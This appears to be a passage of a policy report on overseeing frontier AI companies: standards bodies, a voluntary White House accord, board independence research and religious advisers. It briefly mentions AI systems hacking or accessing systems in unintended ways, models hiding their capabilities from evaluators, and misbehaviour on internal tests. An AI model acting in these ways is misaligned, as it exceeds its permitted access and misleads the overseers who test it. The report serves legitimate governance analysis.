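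Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

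The authority would set rules for how companies test a model before releasing it and how they report accidents, and would decide who is qualified to audit them, according to later reports summarised in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would also turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific requirements, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does now. If it did not, it would rely on the auditors and the companies for what it knew about any particular model.

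The same site reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and then, until June 2026, a senior adviser on AI at the White House. His background would probably give him access to both the companies and the administration, but the public might not regard him as independent of either. The reports do not specify who else would sit on the authority's board, how much each company would pay or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

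Without a government supervisor, the authority could not make membership compulsory, as it is for FINRA. A brokerage firm that quits FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, while an AI company that quit the authority could go on selling its models. It would also be hard to give a purely private body such power. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private organisation probably cannot exercise that much government power on its own. Competing AI companies that agreed to delay their products might also face an antitrust case.

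Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She said these tools include a requirement to fix the faults, ways to tell outsiders about a failed test and a clear division of responsibility.

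The best defence of an industry body is that it can start soon, and legislators can give its rules legal force later. Common standards would also be useful in themselves. Stelling and colleagues found safety frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider", whereas if a company agreed to a precise rule, it would be obvious when the company broke it. But the defence depends on the later law. Until then, the body's main sanction would be embarrassment, which at Axon and DeepMind Health led to product changes and minor repairs but not to decisions that would have limited the owner's freedom.

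### The White House accord

These three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, made a different set of promises in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord set no dates. Stan reported that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting in early December with the government's AI task force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, the target date for a meeting of its directors' committee.

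The auditors' task is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Judging systems by their designers' intentions limits the auditors' task, because a model can do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous if they wanted it to be very good at finding security flaws.

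The auditors have no binding deadline. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

The obvious weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the same feature in proposals for private AI regulators, because an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. LawAI would instead require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. That should work reasonably well for accidents that are fairly common and not too large, but the incentive is much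 weaker for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the insurer.

In the accord's defence, ordinary companies also pay for audits of their accounts, and few people consider those audits worthless. The accord also removes part of the conflict of interest by having the auditor report to independent directors rather than to managers. Outsiders can easily check the dates. Oddly, though, the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Each company will also write its own standards, so clean reports from different companies may not be comparable.

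### A standards board modelled on accounting

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, proposed a remedy for this twelve days before the companies signed. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A new AI regulator, including a FINRA for AI that reports to a Treasury official, would therefore follow the wishes of whoever was president.

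He also thinks AI companies already have much of the oversight a regulator would want. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, about 450 of them in the past year, and once refused to put live face recognition on police body cameras. Outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute examine some models before release. In his view, the industry still lacks an independent check that each company followed its procedures, and a common written standard for that check.

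Accounting once had a similar gap. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and the profession ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

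An AI standards board on these lines would have full-time, salaried members without company ties. It would write the requirements, and a separate corps of auditors would visit each company to verify that it had met them. Governments could influence who sat on the board but could not rewrite a rule for a favoured company. The board would not need access to every model, because the auditors would inspect them, and it would not decide on individual releases. It would rely on others, such as stock exchanges, regulators or large customers, to insist on compliance.

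The comparison with accounting makes the job look easier than it is. Accountants had centuries of bookkeeping to draw on when they wrote their standards, and nobody has a comparable record of how to make a frontier model safe. Gadinis can reply that auditors would check procedures rather than safety. They could verify that a company ran its monitoring software during a dangerous test, which OpenAI had failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in. These checks would be useful, even though a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

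Independence could also come slowly. The accountants' committee took 28 years to become independent, and it changed because it wanted access to American investors, which the SEC controlled. An AI board would need a body with similar leverage over it. If that body were a federal agency, the president would regain influence through it, although a veto over appointments is a much smaller power than control of a regulator. Sharing the veto among several countries, as the accountants do, would reduce that power further.

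### A citizens' assembly

All of these bodies would leave the main decisions to experts, executives or officials. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed a citizens' assembly on AI in the magazine *Noema* in September 2026. In earlier books, she argued that a large, varied group of ordinary people can reason better than a small group of experts, because its members notice different things.

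Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually draw its members by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members are paid to meet over several weekends, when they hear from and question experts and campaigners, discuss the issues in small groups and vote on recommendations. A government normally provides the money and sets the question. Nobody campaigns for a seat, so companies can't influence the selection with donations. Members also have no career in the industry to protect.

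The usual objection to an assembly, that people picked at random know too little about AI, also applies to several members of the directors' committees at AI companies, who aren't AI specialists and depend on briefings. Many of the questions are also not technical. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority on how large a chance the public should accept in exchange for better medicines. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. An assembly could put those subjects on the agenda. Just Security similarly called for "user councils" to work alongside oversight boards, academic laboratories and civil society groups.

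Getting anyone to act on the results is harder. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 French citizens to propose climate policies and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". The government then dropped or weakened many of them, and the members later gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of ten for its response. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect. It recommended legalisation in 2017, parliament called a referendum, and two thirds of the voters agreed the following year. The Irish assembly had no more legal power than the French one, but politicians had a clear way to act on its advice.

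A company could also convene an assembly, but it would have much the same control over it as over an advisory ethics board. Meta did something similar in 2023, when it worked with Stanford researchers to ask about 1,500 people in four countries how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the answers.

An assembly would be poorly suited to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because it takes months to organise and a company would be reluctant to show an unreleased model's weaknesses to a hundred or more strangers. It would be better suited to advising on general rules, such as how much risk a standards board should tolerate or which uses of AI should be off limits regardless of test results. Specialists with access to the models would then have to apply those rules.

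## Who should sit on an oversight board, and who should choose them?

An oversight board is more likely to restrain a company if the company neither picks its members nor decides whether they keep their seats. Some members also need to understand the technology, and such people are hard to find outside the industry. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the frontier companies' own staff and contractors. A board looking for experts will often have to choose among former colleagues of the people it oversees.

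### Four meanings of "independent"

"Independent" can mean that a board member does not work for the company, has no financial stake in it, does not need its goodwill to keep the seat, or does not share its managers' outlook. A person can easily meet some of these conditions but not others.

Stock exchange rules define a director's independence mainly by employment and financial ties. Since 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director does not qualify if, for example, they worked for the company in the previous three years or work for a firm that does business with it.

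Some people who don't work for an AI company still have a financial stake in one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Money can also reach board members indirectly. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that chief executives received more excess pay at companies that donated to charities linked to the directors who set that pay. An AI company might gain similar influence over a board member by funding the university laboratory that member runs.

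A law professor who has never worked for an AI company and owns no shares in one passes the tests for employment and money. But her seat may come up for renewal every year at the chief executive's discretion. If she votes in November to stop a profitable release, the chief executive can replace her in January without giving a reason.

A shared outlook is the hardest of the four to detect. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) looked at the hundred largest American companies from 1996 to 2005 for directors who shared a university, home region, academic subject, industry or military service with the chief executive. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but the figure fell to 62% once they stopped counting directors with such ties as independent. At Cardinal Health, a health care company, ten of the thirteen directors counted as independent in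 2000, but only five had no social ties to the chief executive. Another of the ten came from his home town, had attended the same university and had given his son a job.

Kalkar and colleagues report a similar concern about AI evaluators, who often move in the same circles as the companies' employees and think about AI risks in similar ways. A board of such people could be honest and still overlook the same dangers as the company. But a rule against shared outlooks would be unworkable, because nobody can measure them reliably and everyone has some view of AI. Choosing members who disagree with one another is more practical than looking for people without opinions.

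### Do independent directors make a difference?

Most of the research on independence concerns ordinary company boards, and it provides little evidence that independence alone makes a board more effective. In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) compared large American companies over many years. They measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of directors who were also managers. Companies with more independent boards did no better than others. When Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, eleven of its fourteen directors were independent.

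Bhagat and Black also found that unprofitable companies tended to make their boards more independent. This makes simple comparisons hard to interpret, because independent directors may join companies that are already in trouble.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, got around much of this problem by using a change in the law. After the Enron scandal, Congress and the stock exchanges forced many companies to add independent directors, whether or not the companies were doing well. The researchers followed 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005 and found that, on average, the new directors neither helped nor hurt company performance.

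The average combined two opposite effects. To estimate how hard each company was for outsiders to understand, Duchin and colleagues used the number of financial analysts who followed it, the size of the analysts' forecasting errors and how much the analysts disagreed. A typical increase in independence (one standard deviation) raised annual profit by 1.6% of assets at companies that were easy to understand and lowered it by 2.2% of assets at companies that were hard to understand. The published version of the paper (Duchin and colleagues, 2010) reached the same conclusion.

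A frontier AI company probably belongs in the second group, which suggests that well-meaning outsiders could do harm if they do not understand the company. But an oversight board might also lower profits by doing its job, such as when it delays a model that needs more work. None of these studies measured harm to people outside the company.

Some companies satisfied the new rules without replacing anyone, because the official definition let them reclassify existing directors as independent (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, 2017).

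Investors seem to value independent directors. Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen studied 229 directors who died suddenly between 1994 and 2007, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the company's performance. According to a summary by HKUST (2011), a university in Hong Kong, share prices fell by 0.85% on average when one of the 108 independent directors died. In an earlier version of the study, Nguyen and Nielsen (2009) found that the price fell less if the director had joined under the current chief executive or had served for a long time.

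That result fits the best evidence on who should choose directors. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) calculated the share of each board's directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. The average was 47% across about 1,500 large, medium and small American companies from 1996 to 2010. Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly, but a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of these directors weakened that link by about two thirds. Chief executives with more such directors also earned more, but their pay did not depend more on results.

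Even formally independent directors behaved much like insiders if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, while those who were there first were stricter. Coles and colleagues had to guess which chief executives had been dismissed, and counted any who left before the age of 60. They also used the same change in the exchange rules as Duchin and colleagues to test whether the later arrivals caused the weaker oversight, and the results mostly held. Companies that had to add independent directors appointed them under the current chief executive, so a reform meant to strengthen boards also gave chief executives more directors of their own choosing.

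A founder who is still chief executive has been at the company longer than almost every director, so it matters who else had a say in appointing them. The best argument for a body like Anthropic's trust is that it gives people other than the founder a say in those appointments.

### Experts can monitor better or take more risks

Directors with experience in an industry might notice what others miss, or they might sympathise with managers who face familiar problems. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, called these the "expert monitor" and "compromised monitor" hypotheses and tested them on S&P 500 companies between 2000 and 2007. About a quarter of the independent directors had worked in their company's industry.

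The evidence favoured expert directors as monitors. Companies with more of them on their audit committees showed fewer unexplained accounting adjustments, a common sign that managers are manipulating results, and were less likely to misreport deliberately. To check whether honest companies were just attracting experts, Wang and colleagues compared companies that had many related businesses nearby with companies that had few, because this affected the local supply of experienced candidates. The benefit remained, and it was concentrated in companies that outsiders found hard to understand, where Duchin and colleagues had found that independent directors could do damage.

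Experience on the committee that checked the accounts made a difference to them, but experience on the full board made no clear difference. An AI company would therefore probably gain more from putting an expert on its safety committee than elsewhere on the board.

Evidence from banks suggests that putting experts on a board may not reduce risk. Minton, Taillard and Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. The experts seem to have supported risks that were good for shareholders at the time. Their earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (2010), found that a higher share of independent directors was associated with lower risk as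 measured by share prices. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck studied 200 German cooperative banks in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (2015) and also found that expertise was associated with more risk, with no improvement in performance. They suspected that overconfidence was the cause.

These findings may be compatible. An expert is equally well placed to catch managers who deceive shareholders and to see the profit in a gamble that shareholders would welcome. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about such gambles. An AI expert might behave quite differently on a board that must put safety first than on one that answers to shareholders, but nobody has tested this.

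Estimates of how many directors understand AI differ widely. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cited a report finding that only 13% of S&P 500 companies had at least one director with AI expertise. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* found AI skills in about a fifth of non-executive directors at the same companies. The second count must use a much looser definition. Running a company's technology department is valuable experience, but it would not prepare someone to judge whether a model is hiding what it can do.

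### Getting expertise without depending on the industry

A board can hire its own technical staff so that members don't have to be specialists. The staff would read evaluation results before meetings and tell members which questions managers had failed to answer. The staff need some of the same protection as members. For example, an engineer on loan from the company will go back to it, and so has a reason to avoid criticizing it. Permanent posts at competitive salaries would help, but they are expensive.

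Commissioning experts is cheaper for occasional questions, and DeepMind Health's reviewers did this when they hired a security firm. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by an outside "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues note that the firm pays even when the regulator chooses the reviewer. An oversight board with that power could choose its own expert and have the company pay. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling the same company advice on fixing the problems they find, since the advice could be worth more to them than the evaluation.

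According to Axios, the National Association of Corporate Directors found that only 17% of boards had a plan to educate directors about AI. Yet a few days of instruction can teach a former judge what an evaluation measures and when to distrust a reassuring average, though it won't equip her to check the results herself. For people who do the checking, Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which can slip test cases into analysts' ordinary work without telling them.

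Recusal means that a member with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that would bar evaluators from assessing a company if they or an immediate family member owned shares in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a milder version, because a total ban would exclude too many experts. The person leading an audit would not be allowed to hold shares in the company, while the rest of the team would only have to disclose theirs.

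A board needs enough members to make decisions when some recuse themselves. If three members of a nine-seat board withdraw and a decision still needs five votes, five of the remaining six have to agree. Anthropic's safety committee has two members, so a single recusal would leave one person to decide. Someone with shares in every leading AI company would have to withdraw so often that it would be better to require them to sell the shares as a condition of membership.

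### Five ways to choose members

A company that chooses the board's members can find people quickly and knows which skills it needs, but it can also avoid known critics without openly rejecting anyone. The dispute over Google's council showed that a company's choices can lack legitimacy even when they include people with different politics. Even managers who do not intend to weaken the board will tend to choose people they know and find reasonable, and the study of social ties suggests that this is enough to make directors more lenient.

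Sitting members can choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, but they may choose people they already know. A British review of corporate boards in 2003 found that almost half of the non-executive directors it surveyed got their seats through personal contacts or friendships. A company could exploit that habit by befriending a few members and suggesting candidates to them. Advertising vacancies and publishing the shortlist would make this harder.

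A government that appoints board members can claim to act for the public, and voters can replace it. But ministers may want loyal members, and a government that buys AI systems or wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival has its own reasons to avoid appointing strict ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to insulate the body that licenses AI evaluators from political shifts and from government limits on funding and pay. Giving the legislature a share of the appointments would make it harder for one administration to capture the board, but seats could stay empty while the legislature and the administration argue.

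Outside organisations, such as universities, trade unions and professional societies, can nominate people whom neither a company nor a minister would have considered. Rosenbacke and colleagues sketch a body of five to seven members, with one seat each for AI safety research, public health (or a similar field), institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No laboratory or fund that the body judges could have a seat. They specify the fields but not the organisations that would nominate members, so somebody would still have to decide who represents AI safety research. A company could try to influence that decision, or donate to whichever organisation won the right to nominate. Nominees may also feel bound to defend their organisation's interests, even though the board needs them to judge each case on its merits.

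If members are drawn by lot, as in citizens' assemblies, nobody chooses them. Juries are the familiar precedent, and Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from them that "the right to say no was never reserved for experts." A board that needs expertise could instead draw its members by lot from a list of qualified candidates. The company's best chance to shape the board's membership would then be to influence who gets onto the list.

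A lottery cannot correct a biased list, and on a small board, chance can turn a minority of the list into a majority. If three in ten people on a long list would side with the company in most disputes, they would have a majority in about 10% of draws of nine members. If six in ten would, they would have a majority in about 73% of draws. Dividing the list by background and drawing a few names from each part would reduce the risk of a lopsided board, provided the parts are balanced.

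### A nine-seat board

Terms of office affect how quickly a company could take control of a board. On a nine-seat board with staggered three-year terms, three seats fall vacant each year, and five votes make a majority. The table shows how many members the company would have appointed after each annual round, assuming it chose none of the original members.

| Annual round | Company fills every vacancy, three-year terms | Company fills every vacancy, one-year terms | Company fills one vacancy in three, three-year terms |
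|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Second | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Third | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

On a nine-member board with one-year terms, a company that fills every vacancy can replace all the members at the first round of appointments. If terms are staggered so that three seats open each year, it can't appoint a majority until the second round, a year later. In the meantime, the original members can publish what they know, finish an investigation or appeal to a regulator. If others fill two of every three vacancies, the company never has more than three appointees and needs the support of two other members to win a vote of the full board.

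The delay can be shorter than the table suggests. If two of the original members resign during the first year and the company fills their seats as well, it has five appointees and a majority. If five members are enough to hold a meeting, three company appointees can also outvote the others when only two of them attend. The board can prevent both problems by letting the remaining members fill unexpected vacancies and by requiring five votes for any important decision, however many members attend. However, with the five-vote rule, absences would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

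Renewable terms can give the company influence before it appoints anyone, since members who want another term have a reason to please whoever grants it. A single non-renewable term removes that incentive and could last longer than three years, perhaps six, with three seats falling vacant every two years. But Coles and colleagues quote the governance expert Nell Minow, who says that directors find it harder to press a chief executive for answers the longer they stay. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, so members with long terms would need regular training or well-informed staff.

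Members who depend heavily on their fees may hesitate to offend whoever sets them, but unpaid seats favour people who are rich, retired or employed by someone with an interest in the result. Fixing the fee for the whole term solves part of the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay members from a pool funded by AI laboratories and investors, with no contributor providing more than 20%. The pool would therefore need at least five contributors, and the board could continue if one withdrew.

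They would also let only a majority of the other members remove a member. This works while most members are independent. But after the second round on the nine-seat board, the company's six appointees could expel the last three original members one at a time. Requiring a three-quarters vote would not help, because six of the eight other members is exactly three quarters. Allowing removal only for cause would protect members better if a court or other outside body had to confirm the facts.

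A member's early departure may be a warning sign. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* found that after independent directors left unexpectedly, their companies had worse results, faced more shareholder lawsuits and were more likely to have to correct their accounts. The study used departures caused by deaths to check whether losing a director had itself caused these problems, and concluded that directors were more likely leaving because they expected trouble. A charter should therefore let departing members publish their reasons, and no secrecy agreement should stop them from naming the decision they objected to.

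## Should religious members have seats?

Several AI companies now ask religious leaders and scholars for advice, but no frontier company is known to have given one of them a vote on whether to release a model. A religious member of an oversight board is someone chosen for holding office in a religious tradition or being a scholar of one. Explicit proposals to reserve seats for them seem to be rare. Most of the public debate is about whether companies should consult religious people at all, so its arguments need to be adjusted somewhat before they apply to board seats.

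### Anthropic's meetings

In late March 2026 Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders from churches, universities and business to its headquarters. They spent two days in discussions and had a private dinner with senior researchers, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Currier's *Can AI be a ‘child of God’?* (2026). The main purpose was to refine Claude's constitution, which Nossel had criticised because nothing enforces it. Anthropic trains Claude to check and revise its own answers against the constitution, so an adviser who gets a sentence changed could affect how the model answers millions of people.

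Anthropic chose whom to invite. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, got his invitation through a friend of a friend after the company asked for names. He found everyone keen to listen, but also recalled a question about "what do we do with this information now that we have it".

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings and praised its intellectual seriousness in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026). Staff first explained the company's models in plain language. The guests then gave their views on questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot to learn to read.

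By May, Anthropic had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes one practical result. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants discussed how a mentor can serve as a kind of outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before an action with serious consequences, and it misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic published no figures and does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the tool's reminder and how much from pausing to use it.

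These advisers therefore help to shape a model's values, but they have no power over the company. Anthropic hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution and the choice of evaluations. Some websites have reported that Anthropic has a "Theological Advisory Board", but the reports are unconfirmed, and Anthropic does not mention such a board in its description of the meetings.

### The Faith-AI Covenant

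The Faith-AI Covenant is an attempt to write principles that AI companies and religious groups would both adopt voluntarily. Its organisers are the technology firm Precognition and the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that works with religious leaders on problems such as extremism and child protection. At the first roundtable, in New York on 30 April 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic met Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox, Jewish and Mormon groups, among others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*.

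At the third roundtable, in Nairobi on 13 October, Christian, Muslim and interfaith leaders discussed young people's well-being, radicalisation and the place of African languages in digital systems (Christian Daily International, *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable*, 2026). A final summit is due in Abu Dhabi.

An advisory steering group will then oversee a plan to establish the covenant and will "implement and monitor" some of the results, according to *Plans for Global Roundtables Focus on Moral Boundaries of AI*. This is the closest any current religious initiative comes to overseeing companies, because monitoring means checking what they do after they make a promise. But the covenant will have no legal authority. The steering group would also need information from the companies, which they could withhold unless they had promised to provide it.

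Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later went into British politics, chairs the Covenant. She is also chief executive of Precognition, which advises governments and companies on AI (The Decoder, *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*). If the steering group is to judge AI companies, it should publicly name any that are Precognition's clients.

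### Advice to believers and governments

Other initiatives are aimed at religious communities or lawmakers. In March 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy organisation, and the network AI and Faith appointed a steering committee for their joint project, Religious Voices and Responsible AI. IST's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) lists 15 members, including Green, who are mostly Christian and Muslim scholars, computer scientists and policy experts. The committee advises the project's staff, not a company. By November the project had produced courses for Christian and Muslim communities, including a five-unit handbook for Muslim participants. The courses are available through AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* (2026).

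The G20 Interfaith Forum gives policy advice and tries to bring religious views to the attention of the G20 governments. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), a draft paper from May, says that faith voices "must be represented at the policy table", but it does not ask for seats on any company's board. It recommends that governments set an international standard for AI, create a task force on children's well-being and refuse to treat AI systems as legal persons. Companies would have to work with religious groups, among others, to make AI safe.

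Pope Leo XIV has also called for stronger oversight. In May 2026 he published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. In it he insists that algorithms influencing public life must be transparent, open to challenge and "subject to independent oversight", in the words of The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026). In October he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He can influence Catholic legislators, engineers and investors but has no legal power over AI companies.

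Just after signing the encyclical, the Pope created a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions (Spadaro, *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). In September, the US Catholic bishops formed an AI task force, which has met technology leaders and is approaching lawmakers (Gina Christian, *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*, 2026). In November, Harvard Divinity School began a programme in which religious leaders and AI developers examine the values that shape AI systems (Harvard Divinity School, *HDS Launches Artificial Intelligence, Religion, and Ethics Initiative*, 2026). These groups can persuade people, but companies can ignore them.

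### What a seat would add

Advocates of religious involvement have mostly asked to be heard rather than to vote. In October 2025, religious leaders and academics met in Rome and urged the world's believers to "convince AI labs" to put human values first (Deseret News, *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith*, 2025). Two years earlier, a British commission on AI, faith and civil society complained to the government that its AI safety summit included almost nobody from civil society outside a few academic institutes (The National, 2023). People who design oversight boards have also paid little attention to religious seats. Rosenbacke and colleagues assign the seats on their proposed board to five fields, none of them religion.

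There are no detailed proposals to compare, but a hypothetical case shows how a board seat can differ from an advisory role. Suppose a company has built a chatbot companion, and its tests show that lonely users feel better after a week but see their friends less after three months. A religious adviser who hears about this can warn the company that the product is harmful. A member of a board with authority over releases can demand the full results, vote to delay the product and put the reasons for that vote on record. The adviser may understand human relationships just as well, but the company can launch the product without showing the adviser the tests.

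### Arguments for religious seats

Green's main argument for consulting religious thinkers is that religions have spent thousands of years working out how to form good character. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees, and said at the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical that the moral questions AI raises "are not questions a lab can answer". In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), a participant likewise found that some of the most urgent questions about AI had very old answers.

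Su (2026) argues in *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment* that AI researchers who ask how to make a powerful being reliably good are asking a version of a theological question, whether or not they realise it. She also argues that Christian political thought has something to offer them.

This experience is clearly relevant to a model's character, but less obviously helpful when a board must decide whether a test for hacking ability was good enough. Some religious communities also know how to turn down useful technology, which companies find very difficult. The Amish decide carefully which devices to accept, and many Jews limit their use of technology on the Sabbath. David Zvi Kalman, a researcher on Jewish thought and technology whom Richardson cites, expects Judaism's most distinctive contributions to AI policy to come from communal practices like these rather than from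 abstract theology. A person who has lived by such rules might be less easily persuaded that a company must release a product because it can.

Another argument is the number of believers. Deseret News puts the world's religious population at six billion, and Shields says that leaders with billions of followers ought to have a voice. She credits them with "expertise of shepherding people's moral safety". It is odd for a handful of companies to shape how people think about death, family and forgiveness without hearing from the communities where most people learn about them. However, believers seldom elect their leaders and often disagree with them. If its organisers balanced the draw by religion, a citizens' assembly would include believers roughly in proportion to their numbers, without anyone having to decide who speaks for them.

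Religious members could also be more independent of the industry than most AI experts. A bishop or a professor of Islamic law probably doesn't own stock options in an AI company or hope to work for one. Pope Leo's demand for independent oversight somewhat supports this argument, although overseers can be independent without being religious. But churches and universities accept donations and invest their savings, sometimes in technology companies. Religious members would need to disclose such ties, as other members would.

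Religious members should also disclose money from campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence, gives grants to religious projects and convenes faith leaders in several countries. The head of its religious programme helped lead the writing of the G20 Interfaith Forum's draft. These ties don't make the draft wrong, but members who are independent of AI companies may still have ties to other groups with a stake in the debate.

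The last argument concerns public trust. In *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*, Elizabeth Vish of the Institute for Security and Technology says that society will do better if citizens' ethical and theological beliefs inform its approach to AI. Her project brings the discussion to faith communities so that their members can join the public debate. A respected religious board member could explain the board's decisions to people who would never read a safety report, and those people would listen if the member resigned in protest. But religious board members can also give a company credibility it has not earned if they vouch for models whose test results they have never seen.

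### Do theologians notice things that engineers miss?

If religious expertise is useful on a board, people who have it should notice things that others miss. Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* by interviewing eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation and eight theologians who specialise in Catholic social teaching. This teaching is the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society, and Pope Leo's encyclical draws on it.

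Each participant received a handout explaining six principles, including human dignity, solidarity and subsidiarity (the idea that people should make decisions at the most local level possible). Participants also received descriptions of 12 design features, seven for social media and five for language models. These included a recommendation algorithm that users can understand and adjust, and a chatbot that makes clear it is not human. The interviewer asked which features the participant would choose for each principle and why.

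The engineers and theologians agreed on a good deal. For instance, all sixteen cited the need to reduce consumption when explaining some of their choices under "care of God's creation". Whenever the numbers choosing a feature differed by three or more, more theologians than engineers had chosen it. All eight theologians thought the adjustable algorithm served human dignity, but only three engineers did. When explaining their choices about dignity on social media, six theologians and one engineer mentioned users' control over their own lives, which was not in the handout.

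Conwill and colleagues conclude that the engineers had a narrower view of the principles than the theologians but did not misunderstand them. With a short explanation, engineers can do fairly well by themselves, though theologians add depth. The researchers suggest involving religious experts throughout the design process, not only to define values at the start.

The evidence that the groups differ is thin. Only three of the 72 comparisons between them (12 features for each of six principles) were statistically significant by the usual test, which could easily happen by chance. The theologians generally chose more features, but a longer list is not necessarily better. One engineer said that a designer following a principle should pick only one or two features, "otherwise you're going to do it poorly".

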